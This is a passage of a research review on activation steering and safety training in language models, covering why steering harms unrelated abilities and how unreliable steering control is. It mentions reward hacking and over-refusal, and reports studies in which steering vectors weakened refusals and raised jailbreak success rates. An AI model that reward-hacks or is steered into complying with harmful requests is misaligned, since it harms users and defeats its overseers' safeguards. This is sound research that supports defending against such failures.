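Model size affected the results in the experiments of 2021 and 2022, but a large model can still lose a lot of capability. The models in *Safety Tax* had 32 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the smaller of the two models that gained from training on human preferences.

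The mix of training data probably matters more. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and reports only minimal losses on public benchmarks. According to Bai and colleagues, Ouyang's team kept training the model on ordinary text alongside the human feedback to avoid such losses. Stickland and colleagues also mixed ordinary chat into their fine-tuning of Llama 2, and the model lost little capability. Huang and colleagues trained on harmful questions alone, so nothing in their data helped the model keep its ability to solve maths problems.

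The answers may also do less damage when they resemble what the model would have written. SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only one point in another model that Huang and colleagues tested, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. A larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, and the researchers think their similarity to the distilled model's own writing limited the loss. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has each model write its own safety examples and reports a favourable balance of safety and reasoning.

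The DeepSeek result is weaker evidence than it appears because the model's harmful score fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The training may have reduced capability only slightly because it changed the model only slightly. The evidence on the length of the reasoning in the training examples is also mixed. Short reasoning went with the largest losses in *Safety Tax*, but *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research in which shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. Repeating one fixed thought a thousand times, as in *Safety Tax*, may teach a model something different from reasoning briefly about each question.

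Safety training can also reduce a model's reasoning ability without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues trained their third model, LIMO, on SafeChain, its GPQA score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

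## Why does changing one behaviour damage unrelated abilities?

Adding a steering vector built from refusals can leave a model unable to solve school maths problems, even though refusal has no obvious connection to arithmetic. In the earliest detailed explanation, from January 2024, the damage is random noise. Research from 2026 suggests more specific causes. Steering may move hidden states out of the region that the model learned to handle, draw its attention to the wrong words, or disturb features other than the intended one. Some of these explanations can be tested because they come with a method that should prevent the damage if the explanation is right.

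### Steering as random noise

Since a model computes its token scores from the final hidden state, steering an earlier layer can affect the answer only through the change it causes in that state. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, make three assumptions about this change:

- The final state moves a distance of λ·r. Here r is the steering strength (k in earlier formulas), and λ is the distance moved per unit of strength.
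- On questions about the steered behaviour, each unit of distance raises the score of every aligned answer, relative to every misaligned one, by at least Δ.
- On unrelated questions, the change raises and lowers the scores of right and wrong answers at random.

The first two assumptions lead to a lower limit on aligned behaviour:

B ≥ tanh(Δλ·r + arctanh(B₀))

B is the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it ranges from −1 to 1. B₀ is the value of B without steering. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve that is almost straight in the middle, and arctanh is its inverse. In that middle part, the limit rises in proportion to r.

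The first and third assumptions lead to an upper limit on P, the probability of answering an unrelated question correctly:

P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)·α(1 − ε)·(1 + ½(λσβ)²r²))

P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering. The theorem considers only the T most likely tokens, and ε is the total probability of the rest. The noise has a standard deviation of σ per unit of distance, and β is a positive number that depends on how the noise affects the wrong answers to a particular question. Steering makes some wrong answers more likely relative to the right one and others less likely. α is the smaller group's share of the wrong answers' original probability, so it can't exceed 0.5.

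The strength r appears squared because random changes partly cancel out. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 80% and two wrong answers have 10% each. Noise raises the score of one wrong answer by x, relative to the right one, and lowers the other's by x. The probability of the right answer falls to 78% with x = 0.5, 72% with x = 1 and 52% with x = 2. The losses are about 2, 8 and 28 points, so each doubling of the noise roughly quadruples the damage. On questions about the steered behaviour, the changes don't cancel out because the vector always shifts the scores towards the aligned answers.

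For example, take a model with B₀ = −0.5, which gives misaligned answers 75% of the time, and P₀ = 0.8. Let Δλ = 0.5, α(1 − ε) = 0.5 and λσβ = 0.5.

| Strength r | Lower limit on B, as stated | Lower limit on B, from the proof | Upper limit on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.889 |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.818 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.372 |

B has two columns because the theorem and its proof differ. The proof ends with Δλ/2 where the theorem has Δλ, and the algebra supports the proof. Both versions have the same shape, but the correct one gives a much weaker guarantee at moderate strengths. At r = 2.5, it guarantees aligned answers only 54% of the time, compared with 80% for the theorem as stated.

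This model starts with an accuracy of 0.8, so the theorem proves a loss only once its limit on accuracy drops below 0.8, at a strength r of about 2.83. The example uses the most favourable value of α. If α(1 − ε) were 0.25, the theorem would prove no loss until r reached 4.9.

The theorem also cannot show that gentle steering is safe, although Wolf and colleagues conclude that small vectors leave performance relatively unharmed. It gives only an upper limit on accuracy, and the true accuracy could be anywhere below that. The case that some range of steering strengths does little damage therefore rests on experiments.

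The theorem on accuracy also doesn't cover every question. For a question with T options, it holds with probability 1 − 2/T, which is one half when there are four. In a quarter of cases the noise favours all the wrong answers over the right one, and in another quarter it favours the right answer over all the others, so with very strong steering the model gets about one question in four right, as it would by guessing.

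### Testing the noise theory

Wolf and colleagues steered the raw 13B Llama 2 model away from harmful and racist answers, and steered the chat version towards them. They built each steering vector from 128 pairs of statements. They measured behaviour on 100 harmful instructions or racist statements, and capability on 100 MMLU questions each from international law, medical genetics and high school computer science.

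At a strength of 2.5, the predominant behaviour had reversed in every case, while the probability of correct MMLU answers had fallen only moderately. With stronger steering, that probability approached 25%, as the theory predicts. Scores on a programming test were also highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. Anthropic found a similar "sweet spot" in Claude 3 Sonnet.

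The theory predicts the shape of the curves better than their size. The researchers got values of Δλ from 0.5 to 3 when they fitted it to the behaviour curves, but only 0.1 to 0.4 when they estimated it from the final hidden states. Using the formula from the proof would double the fitted values and widen the gap. The two estimates of λσβ were closer, at 0.33 to 0.66 from the curves and 0.1 to 0.4 from the measured noise.

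A test of the randomness assumption measured how steering changed the scores of the ten most likely answers to each MMLU question, relative to the score of the right answer. The changes formed roughly a bell curve, and its width grew in proportion to the steering strength.

This shows that the changes don't consistently favour right or wrong answers, but they could still have a systematic cause. O'Brien and colleagues' steered model, for example, chose option C far too often. Because the correct letter varies from question to question, a fixed preference for C helps on some questions and hurts on others, so it could look like noise in this check.

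Other results point to causes that depend on the vector. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, for example, steering towards honesty did so much damage because it needlessly corrected neutral text. The noise theory can allow for differences between vectors by giving each one its own σ, but it doesn't explain why they differ.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives how the probability of each next token changes as steering gets stronger. In its analysis, tokens unrelated to the target concept start to become less likely while the concept's own tokens are still gaining probability. Some loss may therefore occur even without noise, because probabilities sum to one and tokens for one concept can gain only if others lose.

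### Leaving the region the model knows

Ordinary text produces only a tiny fraction of the possible hidden states. Researchers often picture these states as lying on or near a manifold, a thin and usually curved surface inside the much larger space of possible states. The model's later layers learned to process states from this region. If steering pushes a state far from the region, those layers may handle it badly.

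*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) uses this idea to explain the damage that steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes do to unrelated abilities. It can treat all three together because each adds something to a hidden state as the model runs. A steering vector adds the same thing every time, whereas what a weight change adds depends on the state.

Researchers gave a model pairs of ready-made answers, such as a restaurant review that praises the food and one that condemns it. Preference is the ratio of the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers, and utility is their sum. If steering changes the probabilities from 3% and 1% to 1.8% and 0.2%, preference rises from 3:1 to 9:1, while utility falls from 4% to 2%.

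In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, preference at first rose steadily with strength and then levelled off. (They measured preference and utility as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite.) Utility was highest near zero strength and fell on both sides. To describe the fall, they assumed that a state's "validity" declines as it leaves the manifold:

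D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here m is the steering strength, m₀ is a strength at which the steered state lies on the manifold, L sets how far the state can go before validity drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. The researchers then modelled utility as

log-odds of utility = β·D(m) + b

where β and b are constants. The curves accounted for at least 96% of the variation in utility in every setting.

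This close fit is weak evidence for the manifold. The researchers allowed different values of m₀, L and p for positive and negative strengths, so each curve had eight adjustable numbers. Such a curve can fit almost any data that has one peak and levels off on both sides.

In the noise theory, Wolf and colleagues' upper limit on the odds of a correct answer falls in proportion to 1/(1 + r²/L), where L = 2/(λσβ)². This is D(m) with m₀ = 0 and p = 1, although Xu and colleagues apply D(m) to log-odds instead of odds. The two theories predict such similar curves that fitting curves can't distinguish between them.

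Xu and colleagues did not measure how far any state was from the manifold. Their measure of utility is also narrower than general capability. If steering shifted a model towards a good review in different words, its measured utility would fall even though the model could still write reviews.

They used their analysis to design SPLIT, a training method that keeps both ready-made answers likely while widening the gap between them. With steering vectors in Gemma, SPLIT scored 1.65 out of 2 on ten *AxBench* concepts, compared with 1.56 for RePS, an earlier method by Wu, Yu and colleagues, and 1.06 for an averaged vector. But with LoRA and direct weight changes in Gemma, RePS scored slightly higher. SPLIT's training doesn't use a manifold, so its success shows that training for utility helps, whatever causes the loss.

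*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt can produce exactly the same hidden state as steering does. The number of possible prompts is limited, and each one produces particular hidden states, which are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points almost certainly gives a point that no prompt produces. Even a vector designed to match another prompt's state exactly would no longer match at the next token.

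The proof applies to weak steering as well as strong, including strengths that cause no measurable loss. So putting a model into a state that no prompt can produce isn't enough to damage it. If the manifold account is right, the damage depends on how far that state lies from the natural ones. The theorem doesn't cover this distance, and a steered state could differ from a natural one by only a tiny amount.

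*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides a more direct test. The researchers gave a model problems such as "What is four days after Monday?" and fitted a surface to its hidden states. They moved the states from one concept to another, either in a straight line or along the surface. If the days of the week lay on a circle, for example, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would cut through the middle, where the model's states don't naturally occur.

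Steering along the surface made the model's answers change smoothly and in order, and its outputs resembled those it gives without steering. Adding a vector, which steers in a straight line, produced outputs that were far from those. This is good evidence that leaving the surface matters for simple, orderly concepts. However, refusal and honesty may not have such a simple geometry, and giving unnatural answers about weekdays is not the same as losing general capability.

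*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) studies activation capping, which changes a hidden state only when it drifts too far in an unwanted direction. The paper argues that smaller interventions are less likely to push a model off the manifold, and reports an "off-manifold push" for each setting from five runs. But this figure measures the size of the intervention, which can't replace a measurement of distance from the manifold. A small push away from the manifold could take a state further from it than a large push along it.

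### Attention to the wrong words

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) traces the damage to attention. Each layer gathers information from earlier tokens through many attention heads. In each head, the current token has a list of numbers called a query, and every token it can attend to has a list called a key. The head multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds the products to get that token's score. A softmax turns the scores into shares of attention.

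Suppose a prompt contains a price with the key (2, 0) and a filler word with the key (0, 2). A query of (1, 0) gives them scores of 2 and 0, so the price gets 88% of the attention. (This example leaves out the constant that real models divide the scores by.) Adding a steering vector of (0, 1) changes the query to (1, 1). Both scores are then 2, so the price gets 50%. Adding (1, 1) instead would give scores of 4 and 2. The gap would still be 2, so the price would still get 88%.

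Steering redirects attention only if it changes some tokens' attention scores more than others'. Luo and colleagues studied vectors added to the queries because these directly affect attention only through those scores. A vector added to the whole hidden state also changes the keys, the information that attention passes on, and the feed-forward updates.

In ordinary text of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens, which the researchers call focus tokens, received 80% of a head's attention. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards seeking power, the focus tokens' share of attention fell by at least ten percentage points in 31% of cases, counting each head at each step separately.

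The steered model sometimes overlooked numbers in the question. In one problem, Ashley's pizza delivery costs $15 and she wants to tip a fifth of that. The model replied that it couldn't work out the total because the cost of the pizza wasn't provided. It made this kind of mistake on 11 of 100 GSM8K problems, and on none without steering. Accuracy fell from 75% to 53%, so these mistakes can explain at most half of the loss.

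If redirected attention causes the damage, preventing the redirection should restore the model's abilities. But removing every part of the vector that changes attention would leave it with no effect, since it acts only through attention. Even removing only the directions that accounted for 20% of the variation among keys almost eliminated the vector's effect on behaviour.

The researchers therefore developed a more selective method, SKOP. They ran the unsteered model on 4,000 examples of maths, instructions, common-sense questions and reading comprehension. For each attention head, they found the directions in which the keys of focus tokens differ most from those of other tokens. They removed these directions from the steering vector in the 20% of heads where the vector was most likely to draw attention away from focus tokens.

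SKOP kept nearly all of the control and most of the capability. Ordinary query steering raised Llama's score on a truthfulness test from 46.1 to 66.1, but vectors for truthfulness and three other behaviours lowered its average on four capability tests from 59.6 to 26.6. With SKOP, the truthfulness score was 65.9 and the capability average was 55.5. The losses without SKOP were large partly because the researchers chose the steering strength that gave the most control.

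This result alone doesn't show why SKOP works. Removing part of a vector also makes it shorter, and a shorter vector might simply do less damage. To rule this out, the researchers shortened the original vectors in the same heads to match SKOP's. The truthfulness scores were almost equal, at 64.5 and 64.1, but capability was 36.4 with the shortened vectors and 62.6 with SKOP. (These capability figures are averages of GSM8K and the common-sense test HellaSwag only.)

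They also steered only the heads most at risk, using either the part of the vector that SKOP keeps or the part it removes:

| Vector added | Truthfulness | Capability | Cases in which focus tokens lost at least ten points of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2% |
| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8% |
| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4% |
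| Removed part, scaled to the length of the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5% |

The part that SKOP keeps provided 88% of the gain in truthfulness and caused only 21% of the capability loss. When scaled to the same length, the removed part controlled the model about as well but did more than seven times as much damage. Across the four steered conditions, capability fell further as more attention left the focus tokens.

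The explanation also implies that steering should do more harm in longer texts, where more irrelevant tokens compete for attention. Luo and colleagues tested this by hiding a fact in texts of different lengths and steering the model to put its answers in quotation marks. Without steering, the model found the fact at least 97.8% of the time at every length. With ordinary query steering, its success rate fell from 99.5% at 1,000 tokens to 72.6% at 16,000. With SKOP, the rate was still 88.2% at 16,000 tokens.

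Together, these experiments are strong evidence that misdirected attention causes much of the damage from query steering, though they used only 100 GSM8K problems, and the long-text test covered one model and one formatting instruction. Adding a vector to whole hidden states must usually redirect attention too, but Luo and colleagues did not measure how much of the damage comes from this.

### Disturbing other features

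Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from the idea that the directions of a model's features overlap, so that moving a hidden state towards one feature also changes how strongly it expresses others. The researchers define collateral damage as the average squared size of these unintended changes:

damage = average of (f · (x − h))²

Here h is the original hidden state, x is the steered one, and f is the direction of a feature that should not change. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results.

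Nobody has a full list of a model's features, so the researchers use the hidden states from ordinary text in place of f. A movement then gets a higher damage score if it lies along directions that the model uses often or strongly. For example, if the typical squared size of ordinary states is 9 along one axis and 1 along another, a step of length 1 has a damage score of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second.

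In Qwen2.5 14B, higher damage scores correlated with lower accuracy on each of six benchmarks, always more strongly than −0.9. But the scores differed largely because the researchers varied the steering strength. Stronger steering raises the damage score and lowers accuracy, so the two would be closely related even if the direction of the movement made no difference.

Their remedy, COAST, offers a better test. It moves the hidden state to a chosen degree of alignment with the target direction without changing the state's length. Many states meet both conditions, and COAST searches for the one with the lowest damage score. The researchers compared it with simple vector addition and with Slerp, which also preserves length but rotates the state straight towards the target. Slerp treats all other directions as equally harmful to disturb, so any advantage COAST has over Slerp should come from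 taking the model's features into account.

They steered four models to comply with harmful requests, so in this experiment a higher attack success rate means stronger control. Compared with vector addition, COAST preserved up to 20 points more accuracy at the same success rate. Compared with Slerp, it made almost no difference:

| Model | Attack success, Slerp | Attack success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
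|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

Most of the improvement over vector addition therefore seems to come from something COAST and Slerp share, probably keeping the hidden state at its original length. Keeping the length doesn't always prevent damage, since von Rütte and colleagues also restored it and still got gibberish when they steered many layers strongly.

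Nguyen and colleagues suggest that COAST sometimes trails Slerp because its search steps are too large and miss the best state. COAST scored higher than Slerp on GSM8K in all four models, by 1.4 points on average, which hints that the features matter. But each benchmark had only 100 questions, so these differences could be chance. The experiments are consistent with damage from disturbed features, but they support this explanation much less than SKOP supports misdirected attention as the cause.

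### Which explanations compete?

Misdirected attention is compatible with either of the other explanations from 2026. It describes how a wrong answer arises inside the model, while the manifold and feature accounts are attempts to identify which changes to a hidden state are harmful. A state that has left the familiar region, or one in which steering has disturbed other features, will produce altered queries, which may match the wrong keys.

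The noise theory is compatible with all of these causes if it only describes how errors look across many unrelated questions. It is harder to defend as a claim that steering has no structured effect on other abilities. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, two vectors of the same length gave similar control but very different losses, and the researchers had predicted which would do more harm.

The manifold and feature accounts differ on which directions are safe. Suppose ordinary hidden states vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. On the manifold account, the first should be safer, because a state can move a long way in that direction and still resemble natural ones. COAST treats the first as more damaging, because the model uses it to represent many things. The accounts don't always conflict, since the manifold can be curved, and moving far in a straight line can then take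 a state off it. But they would often lead to different choices of vector.

The evidence is mixed. SKOP improved results by avoiding the directions in which the keys of important tokens differ most from those of other tokens. SPHERE, the method for editing facts, protected general abilities by avoiding the directions that the original weights use most. Both results suggest that disturbing what the model relies on causes harm. The weekday experiments support the manifold account, since following the natural surface gave better results than leaving it. A direct test would move hidden states equally far in heavily used and rarely used directions, then compare how much scores fall on a sensitive benchmark such as GSM8K.

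Changes to weights may need a partly different explanation. Xu and colleagues found similar curves for weight changes and steering vectors, but they got them by scaling a finished update up or down. Wolf and colleagues argue that fine-tuning takes many small steps and can adjust several behaviours along the way, so it need not add noise to other behaviours as one large step does. That would help explain why training on human preferences improved some large models. Gu and colleagues attribute the damage from fact editing to updates that fit one fact too closely. Their explanation concerns how researchers compute the change, and could be true whichever directions turn out to be harmful.

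## How reliable is the control that the lost capability pays for?

Studies of steering usually report the benefit as an average over many test questions. That average can be modest. With Stickland and colleagues' strongest steering, 74% of prefill attacks still worked. A month later, in July 2024, another team measured the effect on each input separately and found that a vector that works on average often has the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs.

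### Measuring the effect on each input

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built CAA vectors for 40 behaviours in Llama 2 7B chat and Qwen 1.5 14B chat. Most of the behaviours were beliefs, personality traits or risky tendencies, such as seeking power. Each test question had two possible answers, and the researchers measured the gap between their token scores:

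m = score of the answer that shows the behaviour − score of the other answer

The researchers measured m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the line's slope steerability. If the slope is negative, the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that question.

For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely and some were negative. For several behaviours, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. A negative slope doesn't always change the answer, since a model whose gap shrinks from 5 to 4 still prefers the same one. But on these questions, stronger steering pushes the model further in the wrong direction and further reduces its capability.

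Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. The researchers had randomised whether the answer showing the behaviour was labelled A or B, so the vectors should not have favoured either letter. But the vector for accepting neutral changes to the model's goals worked better when the intended answer was B, and one for self-awareness worked better when it was A. Such biases explained much of the variation between questions for some behaviours but left most of it unexplained for others.

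Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector still works when the prompt changes. They added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt or before the user's question. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompt mostly stayed easy, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. But on average the vectors had less effect after the change, particularly in Qwen.

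Steering vectors tended to transfer better between prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both, although this relationship was weak. This is awkward for developers, who often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

### How an average can hide failures

Suppose a model refuses each of ten harmful requests half the time. A developer adds a vector that raises the refusal rate to 95% on seven of the requests but lowers it to 12% on the other three. The average rises from 50% to 70%, so the vector looks like a clear improvement. Another vector might produce the same average by raising the rate to 70% on all ten.

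| | Average refusal rate | Lowest refusal rate on any request |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% | 50% |
| Uneven vector | 70% | 12% |
| Even vector | 70% | 70% |

With the uneven vector, anyone who makes one of the three vulnerable requests gets a harmful answer 88% of the time, compared with 50% before steering. An attacker can also try many requests and keep using the ones that work. The two vectors would look equally good in a study that reported only the average.

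How reliable the control needs to be depends on its use. If a developer wants a more cheerful chatbot, a few gloomy answers do little harm. But a safeguard against dangerous requests has to work on nearly all of them, so its worst cases matter more than its average performance.

### From multiple choice to open-ended text

Tan and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, but people mostly use chat models to write open-ended answers. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argue that a good test of steering should have four properties:

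- It uses open-ended text, or whatever setting the developer will steer in.
- It takes account of how likely the model was to write other things, and not only what it happened to write.
- It allows comparisons between different behaviours.
- It compares the steered model with the unsteered one.

One of their examples shows why the format of the question matters. They steered Llama 2 7B chat to be corrigible, meaning willing to let people change it, and asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model chose to authorise the change when they offered it two options, but when they asked the same question without options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

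Another example shows how a single answer can mislead. The researchers steered the model towards short-sightedness and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. It chose to wait, so the steering seemed to have failed. But at the deciding word, "latter" (the better car) and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%. Sampling again could easily have made the same steering vector look successful.

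Their own test used 50 open-ended prompts per dataset. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that showed its opposite. The researchers then measured how steering changed the rescaled log-probability of each continuation. The figures below cover the quarter of cases in which the unsteered model leaned least towards the intended behaviour, where steering has the most to change. Positive numbers are good in both columns.

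| Vector | Rise for intended text | Fall for unintended text |
|---|---|---|
| ITI, towards truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, against hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, towards hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CAA, towards corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, towards short-sightedness | −0.02 | 0.05 |

Inference-time intervention (ITI), an older method that shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, had the intended effect on both kinds of text. The CAA vector for short-sightedness made both kinds less likely, so the fall in the last column is partly an effect on all the text.

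Pres and colleagues conclude that some steering methods, including CAA, work less well than earlier papers had reported. Their measure isn't on the same scale as the earlier ones, so it can't show how much smaller the effect is. GPT-4 wrote all the continuations, and a steered Llama might express a behaviour in words GPT-4 wouldn't choose. The results are better evidence that success with multiple-choice questions doesn't guarantee success in open-ended text.

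### Which behaviours can be steered reliably?

Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This suggests that reliability depends more on the behaviour, or on the questions used to define it, than on the model. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues looked for the cause in the hidden states used to make the vectors.

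They first checked whether better training prompts would help. For each of 36 behaviours, they built CAA vectors for Llama 2 7B chat in seven ways, using different combinations of instructions, worked examples and ready-made answers. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but none of the seven methods was clearly better than the others. On about a third of the test questions, the vectors shifted the model the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% for one behaviour to 50% for another.

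Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes the same experiments in more detail. Even for the six behaviours that were easiest to steer, steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions, depending on the recipe. More training data would probably not have helped, because for most behaviours a vector built from 150 pairs of examples pointed in almost the same direction as one built from 500.

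Two properties of the training examples predicted reliability. One is directional agreement, which is how closely the differences averaged by CAA point the same way. Suppose two pairs of examples give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), which points in nearly the same direction as both. If the pairs give (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead, the average is (1, 0), which points in a very different direction from either. All four differences have the same length, but the last two mostly cancel out when averaged.

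The real vectors showed this cancellation. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the easiest behaviours and more than four times as long for the hardest. The vector for a hard behaviour is therefore an average of changes that have little in common.

The other property is how well the good and bad examples separate along the direction of the steering vector. The researchers measured each example's position along that direction and calculated

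d′ = (distance between the two means) ÷ √(average of the two variances)

If the means are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap a lot. Higher d′ went with larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

A developer can calculate both properties from the training examples before steering the model, and could use them to drop a behaviour that is unlikely to respond well. But the evidence comes from one small model, one layer and multiple-choice questions. Both properties also describe whole behaviours, so a developer can't use them to predict which individual requests will go wrong.

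The thesis concludes that a single fixed vector is too simple for many behaviours. It also reports that trained classifiers could separate good from bad examples with little or no overlap, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a better steering direction exists, because the classifiers were tested on the same 1,000 hidden states they had learned from, and each state has 4,096 numbers. With so many numbers per example, a classifier can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

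### Unrelated vectors can weaken safety training

A vector can have its intended effect and still change how safely the model behaves in other ways. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested CAA vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and short-sightedness, in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. None of the vectors was meant to affect refusals. The researchers gave the steered models harmful requests, either alone or with one of two simple jailbreaks. One tells the model to begin by agreeing to help, and the other forbids apologies, disclaimers and words such as "cannot".

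Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The effects were much smaller without a jailbreak, typically under 15 points. In Qwen 14B, for example, the average change was 3 points for plain requests and 21 points when the attacker dictated the first sentence. A developer who tested only plain requests could easily miss the problem. The researchers left incomprehensible answers out of the success rate, so a vector couldn't appear to improve safety by making the model write nonsense.

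The direction of the effect was sometimes hard to guess. Steering towards sycophancy generally made the models easier to attack, which makes sense because sycophancy means going along with the user. But steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made them harder to attack. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights did too, and it also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

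A vector's overlap with refusal predicted these effects better than the trait's meaning did. The researchers built a refusal direction by subtracting the average hidden state on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Attacks succeeded more often with vectors that pointed partly against this direction and less often with vectors that pointed partly along it. With the dictated first sentence, the overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models and almost none in the smallest, though there were only nine vectors per model. Removing the overlapping part of a vector reduced its effect on attacks but did not eliminate it.

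MMLU scores showed little sign of any of this. In four of the six models, no tested vector changed the score by more than 3.2 points. The other two varied more than the paper's summary of "typically below 5%" suggests. Llama 2 7B lost up to 8.5 points, and Qwen 7B gained up to 12.3. A developer who looked only at MMLU might have thought that steering had improved Qwen 7B. On the trivia test, each of the four Qwen models had the same score, to one decimal place, with every vector as without one. This is surprising, and may mean that the test could not detect the intervention.

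### Spillover between behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects across a wider range of behaviour. They used five steering methods to make three small models more willing to answer harmful requests, less prone to hallucination or less biased. After each intervention, they tested the model on 17 datasets, which also covered social behaviour, honesty, moral judgment, political views and reasoning. They summarise the unintended changes in one number, called entanglement:

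entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − score without)²)

Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling. If steering raises one score by 10 points, lowers another by 10 and leaves two unchanged, the average change is zero but the entanglement is about 7. The measure counts improvements as well as damage, so it shows how far an intervention's effects spread, not how harmful they are.

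Reasoning scores barely changed, with entanglement below 2% whichever behaviour the researchers steered. Social behaviours, such as flattering users or encouraging them to keep chatting, changed much more, and the worst deterioration reached 76%. Steering against hallucination moved the political views of Gemma 2 2B to the left and those of Llama 3.1 8B to the right. Some side effects were welcome. For example, one method of making models comply with harmful requests also made two of them less likely to distort an opinion when rephrasing it.

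The reasoning scores stayed stable, but both tests were multiple choice, so they may have missed some losses. The researchers also discarded vectors that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled.

The intended effects were unreliable too. Siu and colleagues divide each method's improvement in the target behaviour by its entanglement, and some of the ratios are negative. Entanglement can't be negative, so a negative ratio must mean that the target behaviour got worse, although they interpret it as more spillover than improvement. When they steered Gemma 2 2B against hallucination, the target behaviour got worse with four of the five methods.

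### Three kinds of specificity

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity into three kinds. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, which most studies of capability cost measure. Control specificity means that steering preserves behaviour closely related to the target. Robustness specificity means that it still preserves this related behaviour when inputs are unusual or hostile. Goyal and Daumé found no test of robustness specificity in the 12 earlier steering papers they reviewed.

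They applied the idea to steering against over-refusal, for example of a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. To protect genuine refusals, they included harmful requests in the data used to build the vectors. They then tested each steered model on 100 harmful requests, first plainly and then with 25 different jailbreak prompts added, which gave 2,500 attacks. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

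| Method | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 55% | 45% | 97% | 55% |
| Averaged vector | 58% | 48% | 50% | 93% | 27% |
| Linear probe | 75% | 55% | 47% | 87% | 25% |
| ReFT-r1 | 48% | 58% | 51% | 94% | 32% |
| Partial orthogonalisation | 100% | 54% | 47% | 94% | 30% |

Partial orthogonalisation finds a direction for mistaken refusals, subtracts some of what it shares with genuine refusals, and removes the result from the model's hidden states. This raised the rate at which jailbreaks produced harmful answers from 45% to 70%, even though the model did well on the usual tests. It stopped refusing harmless requests, its MMLU and GSM8K scores showed no statistically significant changes, and it remained safe on 94% of plain harmful requests.

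The other three models also became easier to jailbreak with every method, usually by 8 to 18 points. Goyal and Daumé give these losses as percentages of the original score, so their text reports a drop of 35% to 55% for Llama 3.1 8B, while their table shows 19 to 30 points. The 19-point drop was for a fifth method, which made the model answer fewer harmless requests instead of more. Leaving harmful requests out of the training data made little difference, so including them seems to have given little protection against jailbreaks.

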